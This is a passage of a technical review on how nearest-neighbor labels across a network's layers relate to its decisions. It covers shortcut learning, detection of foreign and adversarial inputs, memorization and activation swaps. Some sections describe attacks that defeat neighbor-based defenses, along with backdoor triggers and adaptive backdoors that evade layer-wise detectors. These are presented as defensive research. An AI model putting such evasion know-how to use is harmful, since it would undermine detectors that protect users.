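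More recent research supports part of the reasoning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that when a network is trained to classify birds, the background's effect on its predictions for land birds photographed on land levels off much sooner than the bird's. It also proves that a simplified model of a network learns the shortcut faster at first if the shortcut's signal is stronger than the real one, even after discounting it for how often it misleads. These results concern when a network learns a shortcut, and don't establish that the shortcut will appear in the first layers.

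The third step is the weak point of the check, because an early peak shows only that something in the image makes the neighbors agree. Most Fashion MNIST images have a prediction depth of 0, and nobody takes this as a sign of a shortcut, because coats and dresses look different. Murali and colleagues argue that an early peak is suspicious for pneumothorax because radiologists find the condition hard to detect, but a task that is hard for people can be easy for a network for legitimate reasons. Without an independent estimate of how difficult the task should be for that network, one can't tell a shortcut from a real feature that is easy to detect.

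Unequal class sizes can also cause a false alarm, because images from a very common class tend to have low prediction depths even without a shortcut. Plotting prediction depths separately for diseased and healthy patients would help show this.

Murali and colleagues set no threshold for how high a peak has to be. They also chose data sets in which they expected shortcuts, so their results don't show how often the check would flag sound data.

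The warning can also come from a method that doesn't use neighbors. In the KMNIST experiment, Murali and colleagues also trained a group of very simple classifiers and measured the uncertainty of their predictions. The patch sharply reduced this uncertainty, just as it reduced prediction depth. On the NIH X-rays, slightly larger versions of these classifiers helped them find simple artifacts but not the chest drains. A network of this kind trained specifically to detect drains reached an AUC of only 0.58. Prediction depth has the advantage here because it is measured in the network under examination, which can recognize more complicated shortcuts.

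### Shortcuts that appear only in later layers

The harm a shortcut does depends on how easy it is compared with the real feature, whereas the check looks for agreement in the first layers. If the real feature takes 100 layers and the shortcut takes 60, the network may well rely on the shortcut even though there will be no early peak.

An experiment by Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, suggests this happens. They added one of three shortcuts to the CheXpert X-rays of one class: faint noise across the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version and attached a linear classifier to each of several layers. They measured how far each classifier's output was from 0.5, the point of greatest uncertainty,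 and compared these distances with those from a network trained on clean data.

With the noise, the classifiers were far too confident in the earliest layers, while with the squares they showed little excess confidence until the later layers. Boland and colleagues think this is because noise consists of simple features that need almost no processing, whereas the network has to distinguish a square from the rest of the image.

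The squares were nevertheless about as harmful as the noise. On balanced test data, the researchers compared how often the network detected the disease when the shortcut pointed to the right answer and when it pointed to the wrong one. The difference was 1.000 for the noise, 1.000 for the fixed square and 0.991 for the moving square. A difference of 1.000 means that the network detected the disease in every patient who had it when the shortcut was correct, and in none when it was wrong. For networks trained on clean data, the differences were 0.131, 0.020 and 0.015.

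Prediction depth would probably miss the squares, but this experiment doesn't prove it because it used linear classifiers and confidence instead of neighbors' votes. A small square changes few pixels, so it should have little effect on the distance between images until a layer has turned it into a strong feature. Predictions for the KMNIST characters with a white patch settled at layer 1, but the patch covered a larger part of a much smaller and simpler picture.

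Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) did use prediction depth in an earlier study, *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*. They planted shortcuts in several data sets and combined prediction depth with a measure of how much two distributions differ to find the layers where each shortcut appeared. They report that a shortcut's visual complexity was correlated with the depth at which it appeared and with how heavily the network relied on it. These results independently confirm that planted shortcuts change prediction depths, and imply that a check limited to the first layers will miss the more complex shortcuts.

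Their method avoids having to guess how hard the task should be by comparing two networks directly. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey of such methods, reports that they trained one network with shortcuts and one without, then used a statistical test to check whether the mean depths differed on the same test images. This requires a data set known to be free of shortcuts, which someone worried about hidden shortcuts usually lacks. The survey also points out that the shortcuts were all artificial, such as red squares and curved lines, so it is unclear how well the method works on natural ones, such as differences between hospitals.

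Finding the layer where a shortcut appears also doesn't identify all the layers responsible for it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) concludes that shortcut learning is spread over the whole network, so a peak at layer 4 doesn't mean that repairing layer 4 would be enough. The training method Boland and colleagues proposed in 2025 accordingly works on many layers at once. They first train a "teacher" network on a fifth of the data, selected to contain no shortcuts. A second network then learns from the remaining data while matching the teacher's predictions at several layers. This reduced the difference in detection rates from 1.000 to 0.079 for the fixed square, but only to 0.377 for the noise, the shortcut that had been visible in the earliest layers.

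## Inputs from outside the training data and inputs altered to deceive

Without changing the training data, researchers can also give a trained network inputs it wasn't trained for, or inputs altered to produce a wrong answer. Papernot and McDaniel designed the Deep k-Nearest Neighbors procedure for both kinds of input. If a credible prediction needs support from the training data at every layer, a letter shown to a digit classifier should lack that support, and so should a stop sign altered so that the network classifies it as a different sign.

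### From nonconformity to credibility

Credibility compares an input's nonconformity with that of held-out images, so a credibility of 0.06 means only 6% of them had equally little or less support for their own labels. Papernot and McDaniel held out 750 images for this comparison (850 for traffic signs). The procedure predicts the label that scores highest, which can differ from the network's prediction. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary test images (on MNIST, 99.1% for the procedure and 99.2% for the network).

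Some ordinary images will also score low. If new images come from the same source as the held-out ones, the true label scores 0.1 or less for up to about one image in ten. Rejecting every prediction with a credibility below 0.1 is therefore likely to discard some correct ones.

### Letters and rotated digits

In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel gave their MNIST network pictures of the letters A to J in computer fonts, and their SVHN network photographs from CIFAR-10. They also rotated each network's own test images by 45 degrees. The table compares mean credibility with mean softmax confidence, the highest class probability in the network's output.

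| Network trained on | Input | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | letters | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

Credibility was lower in every case, but the two columns use different scales. With ten classes, softmax confidence can't fall below 10%, whereas credibility can reach 0. How far each score drops from its level on ordinary images matters more. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, measured a mean credibility of 66% for ordinary MNIST digits, so a drop to 6% is large. But softmax confidence was above 80% for nearly all of Papernot and McDaniel's ordinary test images, so a drop to 33% is also large.

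An input can also have low credibility and still belong to one of the classes. Digits tilted by 45 degrees, for example, have low credibility because the network had no tilted digits among its training examples, but people can easily read most of them.

Foreign inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the training images. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, included such a test, in which a CIFAR-10 network received CIFAR-100 objects from classes it had never seen. They also changed how the neighbors' labels count. Nonconformity treats every disagreeing neighbor as a bad sign, even at early layers where the neighbors of ordinary images disagree too. Raghuram and colleagues instead estimated the usual mix of neighbor labels for each predicted class at each layer, and measured how far an input departs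 from it:

$$T_\ell(x) = \sum_i k_i \log \frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}.$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of neighbors with label $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the usual share of that label. Suppose that at some layer, the ten neighbors of an image classified as a cat usually include five cats, three dogs and two birds. An image whose neighbors have this mix scores 0, and one whose neighbors are one cat, three dogs and six birds scores about 5.0. An image with ten cats as neighbors would score 6.9, because full agreement is unusual at that layer.

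This measure, combined over layers and pairs of layers, detected foreign images better than Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on all three pairs of data sets tested. A detector based on distances to class averages did better still, but it had the advantage of learning from examples of foreign images. In practice, people seldom know in advance what kinds to expect.

### Images altered to change the answer

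An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it, usually too little for a person to notice. It is useful for studying neighbor labels because researchers have the original image and know its true class.

Papernot and McDaniel created adversarial examples with three standard methods. The fast gradient sign method changes the pixels in a single step. The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps, with the same limit on how much each pixel may change. The Carlini-Wagner method searches for a very small change, just enough to produce a wrong answer.

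Papernot and McDaniel then counted the distinct labels among the 75 nearest training examples of each traffic sign. In the lower layers, altered signs had more distinct labels among their neighbors than the originals did. For both, the number fell in layers closer to the output. Fewer of the altered signs' neighbors had the label that the network predicted, especially when the signs were altered with the Carlini-Wagner method. Papernot and McDaniel concluded that the alteration makes the early representations ambiguous, and that later layers magnify its effect until the neighbors come from the wrong class instead of the true one.

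The number of distinct labels can't show the direction of the change. The procedure's predictions, which depend on the neighbors at all layers, are better evidence. If the early neighbors still have the true label, they can outvote the late ones, and the procedure then gives the right answer. The table shows how often this happened.

| Data set | Method of alteration | Network's accuracy | Accuracy using neighbors |
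|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fast gradient sign | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | basic iterative | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | fast gradient sign | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | basic iterative | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | fast gradient sign | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| Traffic signs | basic iterative | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Traffic signs | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

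The gain ranges from 7 to 94 percentage points, mainly because the methods change an image by different amounts. With the settings used here, the Carlini-Wagner method only has to make the wrong class win by a small margin, so an image can keep most of its original neighbors until the last layers. The other two methods can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount (a quarter of the brightness range on MNIST), and they use much of that allowance even when a smaller change would be enough.

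The size of the change to an image doesn't fully explain how many right answers can be recovered. The basic iterative method had the same pixel limit as the fast gradient sign method, but fewer right answers could be recovered from its images. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that the iterative method gives an image some real characteristics of the wrong class, which would also explain why images made this way often fool other networks.

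### A decision going wrong, or only an unusual image?

Altered signs might have more varied neighbors just because they are unusual. A control would be to add random noise of equal size to the same signs. Networks generally still classify such images correctly. If their early neighbors were just as varied, the variety would come from the noise and be unrelated to the later mistake. Papernot and McDaniel reported no such comparison. Their results with letters and rotated digits show why one is needed, because those images also had low credibility, although nobody had designed them to deceive.

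The recovered answers are harder to explain as an effect of noise, because they show that the neighbors favored the true class while the output was wrong. But this pattern is almost inevitable when the alteration is small. In the early layers, a slightly altered image has nearly the same neighbors as the original, and for these data sets those neighbors often share its true class, unlike the early neighbors of many unaltered inputs that the network misclassifies. The alteration is designed to make the output wrong, so the neighbors must change somewhere between the early layers and the output. This change shows only that the network magnifies a small difference over several layers, not that the layer where the majority label changes causes the error.

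For adversarial examples, Raghuram and colleagues used a score that depends on which class the neighbors resemble:

$$S(x) = \log \frac{\max_{c \ne \hat{y}(x)} q_c(x)}{q_{\hat{y}(x)}(x)},$$

where $q_c(x)$ is large if the neighbor labels at all layers look normal for class $c$. If someone alters a cat so that the network calls it a dog, the neighbors should look abnormal for a dog and fairly normal for a cat, so the score is high. Raghuram and colleagues expect naturally misclassified images to get medium scores, because their neighbors look fairly normal for both classes. For foreign images, which have no true class to find, they used only the denominator. Their detector outperformed Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and four other methods in almost all their tests with adversarial examples. However, its user has to decide beforehand whether to look for altered images or foreign ones.

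### Attackers who know about the neighbors

The three standard methods are designed to change only the network's output. At first, it seemed much harder to make a single alteration that also changed the neighbors at every layer, so Wallace and colleagues described the procedure as a defense.

Papernot and McDaniel tested the procedure on images they had altered to make the first-layer representations resemble those of images from another class, expecting the representations in later layers to do the same. The alterations changed the procedure's answer for 19.6% of MNIST images when each pixel could change by at most 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and for 70.0% of SVHN images even though the limit was only 0.1.

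They argued that many of these images were no longer deceptive, because the alteration had made the digit ambiguous or turned it into the digit the procedure predicted. If a 3 now looks like an 8, neighbors labeled "8" are reasonable. But they only inspected example images themselves and didn't ask other people to label them. The test also used only one kind of attack, so a failure to change the neighbors could mean the attack was weak.

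Sitawarin and Wagner found a much stronger attack that accounts for the neighbors at all layers. They tested it on their own MNIST version of the procedure, which also used 75 neighbors and was 98.8% accurate on ordinary digits. In the table, the size of a change is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

| Limit on the change | Accuracy, Papernot and McDaniel's attack | Accuracy, new attack | Mean credibility of successful images, new attack |
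|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per pixel | 88.9% | 17.4% | 0.10 |
| no fixed limit, but small changes preferred | 16.0% | 0.0% | 0.05 |
| size of about 3.5 | 50.0% | 0.6% | 0.38 |

With no fixed limit, the new attack also needed smaller changes, averaging 2.2 in size compared with 3.5. When Sitawarin and Wagner raised the pixel limit to 0.3, the limit in Papernot and McDaniel's MNIST test, accuracy fell to zero.

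Some of the altered digits looked different. A few 4s, for example, had closed tops and could pass for 9s. But when the attack limited the change to each pixel, it usually spread faint changes over the whole image without noticeably altering the digit. So the argument that a successful attack has to change what the picture shows is wrong for many of these images.

Low credibility was still a partial warning sign, since most images altered under a pixel limit scored below 0.1. Rejecting everything below that threshold would miss 28% of these images with a pixel limit of 0.2 and 43% with a limit of 0.3. It would also reduce accuracy on ordinary digits from 98.8% to 91.2%. The attack was designed to keep changes small, not to maximize credibility, so an attacker who targeted credibility could probably get more images past the threshold.

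Credibility pools neighbor labels from all layers, so an image can pass even if the labels don't agree at every layer. Sitawarin and Wagner show the five nearest neighbors at each layer for an image of a 6 that they altered so that the network would classify it as a 5. Most of the neighbors are sixes at the first layer and fives at later layers, and nearly all are fives at the last layer.

Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector against another attack aimed at the neighbors' labels throughout the network. Their detector generally did better than the other methods, but on SVHN a detector that doesn't combine layers had higher average precision, so using more layers doesn't guarantee a better defense.

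### Detectors that follow an input through the layers

More recent detectors keep the readings in order. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, used clusters in place of nearest neighbors. Their method works in four steps:

1. Compress the representations at each layer, which can contain more than a million numbers, too many for distance-based methods such as clustering to work well.
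2. Group them into clusters and record which labels are common in each cluster.
3. Use an input's clusters to estimate the probability of each class at each layer.
4. Compare these estimates with the typical pattern for the predicted class.

The resulting score is used to detect natural mistakes, images from outside the training data, and adversarial examples. Capelli and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on VGG16 and a vision transformer, with much less computation. A user can't tell from the score which of the three problems applies to an input.

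Other detectors look for backdoors. In a typical attack, someone adds a trigger, such as a small white square, to some of the training images and relabels them as a chosen target class. The trained network works normally on images without the trigger, but it might classify any cat with a white square as a truck.

A method called Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) searches for such inputs with a set of clean, correctly labeled images. At each layer, it sorts these images by their distance from the input and finds the first one with the predicted label:

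$$R_\ell(x) = \min\{\, j : y(v_{(j)}) = \hat{y}(x) \,\},$$

where $v_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th nearest clean image. An ordinary truck might have ranks of 1, 1, 1 and 1 over four layers. For a cat with the trigger, the first truck might be in 40th place, then 25th, 3rd and 1st. TED learns which sequences are normal for clean images and flags the others. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) describes a similar delay using class averages. In the second half of the network, ordinary images of the target class approach its average before images with the trigger do.

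Attackers can make the delay harder to see. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined backdoors that keep triggered images close to the target class through several layers, so their ranks look almost normal. The ranks of triggered images still changed more in total than those of clean images of the target class. In the example, the changes in rank add up to 0 for the ordinary truck and 15 + 22 + 2 = 39 for the cat.

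Mo and colleagues therefore compared each input only with clean images of its predicted class, and gave more weight to layers where that class is more clearly separated from the others. On CIFAR-10, this raised the F1 score, which balances missed triggers against false alarms, from 69.4% to 93.7% for one such backdoor and from 79.3% to 92.9% for another. The method needed 200 clean images per class.

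A nearest neighbor with the predicted label can also be misleading because some image is always nearest, however far away it is. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) plots triggered CIFAR-10 images at four layers of a ResNet-18. At the third of these layers, most of the images lay outside the region occupied by clean images of the target class, yet their nearest clean image still belonged to that class. An input's neighbors can therefore match the network's prediction from layer to layer even though the input doesn't belong to the predicted class, and an attacker can cause this deliberately.

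Le and colleagues added a distance limit. If even the closest clean image of the predicted class is farther away than is normal within that class, the input gets the worst possible rank at that layer. With only five clean images per class, the mean AUC over nine backdoor attacks rose from 0.83 to 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.91 to 0.96 on traffic signs, though AUC fell for two of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10. All nine attacks came from earlier research, so the results don't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who knew about the limit and kept triggered images within it.

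## Changing the layers themselves: do the layers that show agreement make the decision?

A layer can contain clear information about an input's class that the rest of the network never uses. Neighbor labels would reflect this information, but only an intervention would show that it has no effect on the decision.

Suppose the first layer of a small classifier outputs two numbers. It maps cats to points near (10, 1) and dogs to points near (−10, −1). The second layer uses only the second number and outputs "cat" whenever it is positive. Distances between these points depend mostly on the first number, so it largely determines which training examples count as neighbors. The table shows the effect of changing each number separately for a cat, with the second layer left unchanged.

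| Output of layer 1 | Nearest neighbors | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1), unchanged | cats | cat |
| (−10, 1) | dogs | cat |
| (10, −1) | cats | dog |

On ordinary inputs the two numbers always indicate the same class, so the neighbors' labels always match the network's answer. Reading the layers without changing them would not show that the number behind this agreement has no effect on the answer.

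Real networks can also contain information about labels that they don't use in their output. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examines networks that had memorized wrong labels during training. Their hidden layers still supported useful predictions of the true labels, without any change to the trained weights.

### Training some blocks with a shortcut and others without

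In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained different parts of one network on different data. They made a clean and a skewed version of three image data sets. In the clean versions the shortcut is unrelated to the class, and in the skewed versions it nearly always gives the class away:

- CIFAR-10 images with a handwritten digit blended into the upper left corner.
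- Waterbirds, in which land and water birds appear on matching backgrounds.
- CelebA, a set of portraits sorted by hair color, in which nearly all blond people are women and nearly all others are men.

They used three convolutional networks (VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T) and a small vision transformer, DeiT-Ti. They divided each into six blocks, from the first convolution (block 1) to the final linear layer that produces the class scores (block 6). The figures below are for networks that had already learned from ImageNet. The procedure trains two copies side by side:

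1. Start both copies from the same weights.
2. Train the first copy on clean images.
3. Choose some blocks of the second copy and keep their weights identical to the first copy's. Train its other blocks on the skewed versions of the same images.
4. Measure the second copy's error rate on clean test images.

They also ran the reverse, sharing blocks with a skewed network and training the rest on clean images. Let $E_s$ and $E_c$ be the error rates of fully skewed and fully clean networks. For a set of blocks $S$,

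$$\text{encoding}(S) = \frac{E_s - E(S \text{ clean, rest skewed})}{E_s - E_c}, \qquad \text{forgetting}(S) = \frac{E(S \text{ skewed, rest clean}) - E_c}{E_s - E_c}.$$

Encoding is the share of the extra errors that disappears when the blocks in $S$ come from the clean network. Forgetting is the share that remains when only the blocks in $S$ come from the skewed network.

With the digit as a shortcut, ResNet-18's error rate rose from 4.3% to 25.3%. Replacing only block 5 with the clean network's version removed 66% of that increase, and replacing only block 4 removed 46%. No single block accounted for the whole shortcut in any of the networks.

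The blocks' separate contributions also don't add up to 100%. For ResNet-18 on the digits, the six blocks' shares of encoding total 144%, and their shares of forgetting total only 11%. A total can exceed 100% when a shortcut depends on several blocks working together, because cleaning any one of them removes much of the effect, so the same effect is counted more than once. A total falls below 100% when the other blocks can make up for the one that changed. In VGG-11, keeping block 5 clean on the portraits even raised the error rate, from 21.3% to 32.5%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that this block was badly suited to the shortcut, so the blocks around it mixed the shortcut with real features and spoiled those features.

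To account for such interactions, they added blocks to the set $S$ one at a time, starting at the input, and recorded how much each addition contributed. These contributions add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Network and data | Measure | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, digits | encoding | 1% | 40% | 40% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
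| ResNet-18, digits | encoding | 2% | 11% | 26% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, portraits | encoding | 1% | −3% | 9% | 23% | 65% | 6% |
| ResNet-18, digits | forgetting | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 19% | 76% |
| ResNet-18, portraits | forgetting | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 16% | 80% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut and deep layers mostly forget the real features. That order is clear, but which layers count as shallow varies with the network and dataset. The first three blocks did most of the encoding for the digits in DeiT-Ti, but not in ResNet-18, and the portraits' shortcut was encoded mainly in block 5.

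The results partly support the early peaks in prediction depth that Murali and colleagues found for planted shortcuts. A simple mark in the corner affects the network earlier than a pattern as complex as gender, so its label should also become readable earlier. But the results contradict the idea that the decision forms at the peak. Across all networks and data sets in this comparison, the final layer accounted for 67% to 88% of forgetting. When ResNet-18's first five blocks were trained on the skewed digits and only the last layer was trained on clean images, the error rate fell from 25% to about 9%. Most of the information about the real objects had therefore reached the last layer, but in the skewed network that layer had learned to rely on the shortcut.

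These results concern what blocks learn from a data set, measured by average error rates. They don't show what a block does with a single image, and Tsoy and Konstantinov didn't examine neighbor labels.

### Do the last layers memorize?

When Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 with random labels on some images, the neighbors' vote switched to those labels only in later layers. This suggests that the later layers memorize the labels, and resetting layers is one way to test that.

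Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, found support for the idea that the layers showing agreement make the decision. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with shuffled labels until it had memorized them. In the early layers, mislabeled images were grouped by true class, and grouping by assigned label appeared abruptly in later layers. They then rewound one layer at a time, replacing its final weights with weights saved earlier in training. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer brought accuracy on test images back to over 90% of its best earlier level.

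Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) came to the opposite conclusion in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and rewound layers of two ResNets and a vision transformer. They measured whether the network still gave the mislabeled images their wrong labels, instead of measuring test accuracy. Rewinding the final layers made little difference, even when the restored weights came from a point in training when the network had learned fewer than 20% of those labels.

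In a stricter follow-up test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze all the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labeled images only. For most layers of a ResNet-9, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, even though the layer had been retrained without those images. The other layers must already have contained what was needed to produce the wrong labels. Maini and colleagues point out that if the network stops giving the wrong labels, the layer may still have been dispensable, because retraining can settle on a different solution. During the retraining of one layer on MNIST, the network at one stage gave over 70% of the mislabeled images their wrong labels, but by the end it did so for less than 10%.

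The two sets of results can both be right. Better accuracy on the test images, which the network never trained on, doesn't prove that it has forgotten the wrong labels of its training images. Rewinding one layer may repair the general damage that memorizing did while the memorized answers survive elsewhere in the network. Stephenson and colleagues showed that a late layer matters for that damage, but they didn't show that the last layers hold the memories.

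Maini and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed the channels that mattered most for an image, one at a time, until the network's prediction changed. This took 5.1 removals on average for mislabeled images and 15.7 for correctly labeled ones, and in both cases the channels were spread over several layers. The retraining result also held for correctly labeled but atypical images. Each layer could be retrained on typical images alone, and the network still classified the atypical ones correctly. So if the neighbors of a rare bird's image are labeled as birds only near the output, the last layers have not necessarily memorized that image.

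### Moving a mislabeled sentence gradually

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, directly compared readouts and interventions in four 12-layer language models. They trained the models on 12 classification tasks with 15% of the training labels changed. To find which layers mattered for memorizing the wrong labels, they replaced some layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels and checked how many of the wrong labels the model no longer predicted.

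They first tested the methods on cases where they knew which layers had learned the task with wrong labels, because they had let it change only two. Swapping and retraining layers identified one of those two almost every time. A probe for telling mislabeled examples from the rest identified one of them just over 60% of the time. The control favors the interventions somewhat, since it confines learning to whole layers and they also act on whole layers. Still, it is a rare measurement of how often a readout identifies the wrong layer.

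In models where every layer could change, replacing one layer usually reversed less than 15% as much memorization as replacing all 12. In two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined closely, reversing it completely required replacing 7 to 10 layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, although the probe put more weight on late ones.

They also tracked the mislabeled examples along a line between the average representations of their original and assigned classes. The examples moved gradually from the first layers on, and in some tasks they passed the midpoint only in late layers. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped them from reaching the assigned class in every task, while replacing the top six did so in only a few. A majority vote among neighbors would probably miss this gradual movement, since the vote can stay the same while an example moves most of the way toward another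 class. The layer where the vote changes may only complete a shift that began in much earlier layers.

Later layers are sometimes more important than early ones. *Reason to Rote* (2025), which compares language models before and after they memorized wrong answers to reasoning problems, found that the early layers had less influence. Dankers and Titov also found that later layers mattered more for tasks on which a model generalized well.

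### When removing a layer misleads

A drop in accuracy after a layer is removed doesn't prove that the layer makes the decision, because the removal can also stop later layers from using information that is still there. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* switched off the last block of the part of TabICL that compresses each table row into a list of numbers. The network's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points. The accuracy of a linear classifier fitted to the intact representations fell from 0.812 to 0.555 when it was applied to the altered ones. But a new classifier trained on the altered representations reached 0.752, so most of the class information had survived in a form that the rest of the network couldn't use.

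The neighbors' vote already matches most of TabICL's predictions at the first of the twelve layers that follow, and removing any one of the twelve lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. But making the attention uniform in all twelve, so that every row drew equally on all the labeled rows, lowered accuracy by 29 points. This left it below the accuracy of the linear classifier on the representations entering those layers. Changes to the later layers could therefore still make predictions wrong, even though the answer was largely available from the start.

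In TabPFN, by contrast, the neighbors' vote is a poor guide to the model's predictions. Yet making the attention uniform in just the tenth layer reduced accuracy from 0.874 to 0.488, about the same as always choosing the most common class. An important step can therefore happen in a layer where the nearest neighbors show little agreement.

### Swapping activations between inputs

The experiments on shortcuts and memorization change weights, which affects every input. To see what a layer contributes to one prediction, researchers can instead swap activations, the numbers a layer outputs. They run the network on a donor input and a recipient input, replace some of the recipient's activations with the donor's, and run the remaining layers. If the recipient's prediction changes to the donor's, the replaced activations were enough to change it.

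The swap has to be partial. The whole representation at any layer determines the network's answer, so replacing all of it would make the prediction follow the donor at every layer, including the raw pixels. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports a similar result in one language model, where swaps at single layers seemed to restore the answer fully at every depth. The paper treats this uniform result as a sign of a faulty procedure, not as evidence of where the decision forms.

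Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, swapped parts of the representation between images in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count black shapes. This kind of network has a representation for each image patch and one more, the class token, from which it computes its answer. By the middle layers, linear classifiers could predict the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy. But swapping the class tokens of a two-shape image and a one-shape image changed the answer only when done in the final layers.

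The patches containing shapes behaved in the opposite way. In the middle layers, the classifiers could read little about the total count from them, but swapping one could change the answer. In the final layers, the classifiers' accuracy on these patches exceeded 90%, but swapping the patches had no effect on the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing information into the class token in the middle layers. If so, the count can be read from the class token before it is final, and a donor's class token has no lasting effect there because the recipient's own patches overwrite it. They tested 20 image pairs on an artificial task, so the exact layers may differ for photographs.

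On photographs, the result of a swap depends heavily on which part of the representation is swapped. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) combined the sizes of the numbers in one image's representation with the signs, plus or minus, of those in another's, using 2,488 pairs of images from 100 ImageNet classes. In a vision transformer, predictions began to follow the image that supplied the signs from the first block, and by the last block they did so 91% of the time. In ResNet-50, they hardly did so until the last few blocks, where the rate rose to 88%. Neighbor labels show a similar contrast, agreeing suddenly near the end of ResNet152 but earlier in a vision transformer.

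Yıldırım got almost the opposite profile in the same ResNet-50 by swapping the spatial phase, which describes how patterns line up across the picture. Predictions followed the donor about 70% of the time near the second block, and less often in later blocks. Information that determines the class was present early as a spatial arrangement, and the last blocks turned it into averages that the network's final step could use. The swaps therefore show where a particular form of the information affects the prediction, and that form may change several times before the output. Because an early swap can replace much of the network's information about the image, a successful one doesn't show that the decision has already formed.

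Several language-model experiments have found that information can be easy to read at a layer where changing it has little or no effect on the model's final output. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a conversation partner's level of expertise was easiest to read at layer 8, but changing it affected the output only from around layer 36. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an exploratory test in which the state at layer 20 strongly affected which candidate answer the model mentioned next. Swapping that state changed the model's eventual answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap.

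The result also depends on which component is swapped. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), swapping the output of the attention step at layer 39 moved a readout toward the donor's language, but produced the answer expected for that language in only 1 of 80 pairs. Swapping the whole state at the same layer and position produced the expected answer in 29 of 80.

Readouts and interventions sometimes agree. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) studied models that answer questions about sounds they heard earlier. The researchers took a state from a successful run, at the layer where a probe worked best, and inserted it into a failed run. Inserting it at the same layer or up to four layers later often corrected the answer, but inserting it eight layers earlier improved accuracy by at most 7 points. An early layer may be unable to use a state in a later layer's format, which weakens this evidence.

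### Does knowing the location help with editing?

If a layer contains the decision, changing that layer should be an effective way to change the answer. Researchers have tested this mostly on facts stored in language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit at a located layer doesn't show that the layer was necessary or the best choice, because edits elsewhere might work as well. According to Dankers and Titov's summary, the paper found that the success of an edit was unrelated to the layers that a common localization method had picked.

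Later work found that how well localization identifies the best layers to edit varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that write by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, the layers that localization identified were also the best ones to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, edits worked well over a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was only 0.33. Two other localization methods gave very similar results to the first in both models, so the choice of method probably doesn't explain the difference.

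Localization can still reduce the number of parameters that need training. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) located the layers behind an AI agent's failures and trained only those layers on human corrections. For a Qwen model, this worked nearly as well as the broader training used for comparison, with 3.3 million adjustable parameters instead of 15 million.

A failed edit is also hard to interpret. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, argues that an edit tests both whether the location is right and whether the rest of the network responds to the change. An edit at the right layer can fail because the rest of the network doesn't respond. So neither a successful edit nor a failed one settles where a decision forms, and a test of neighbor labels needs to compare layers.

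### A direct test of neighbor labels

The direct test would take an input whose neighbors start to agree at some layer, swap in another input's activations there, and compare the result with swaps at the layers before and after. Since swapping the whole representation always succeeds, the swap should replace only the part that makes the neighbors agree. Let $P_\ell$ pick out a few directions that separate the classes at layer $\ell$, such as the line between the average cat and the average dog. For a recipient $x$ and a donor $z$, the altered representation is

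$$\tilde{r}_\ell = r_\ell(x) + P_\ell\bigl(r_\ell(z) - r_\ell(x)\bigr).$$

It has the donor's position along those directions and the recipient's in every other respect. The experiment could then run as follows:

1. Choose many recipients whose neighbors settle at different layers, and a donor with a different predicted label for each.
2. Make the swap at every layer, using the same number of directions each time.
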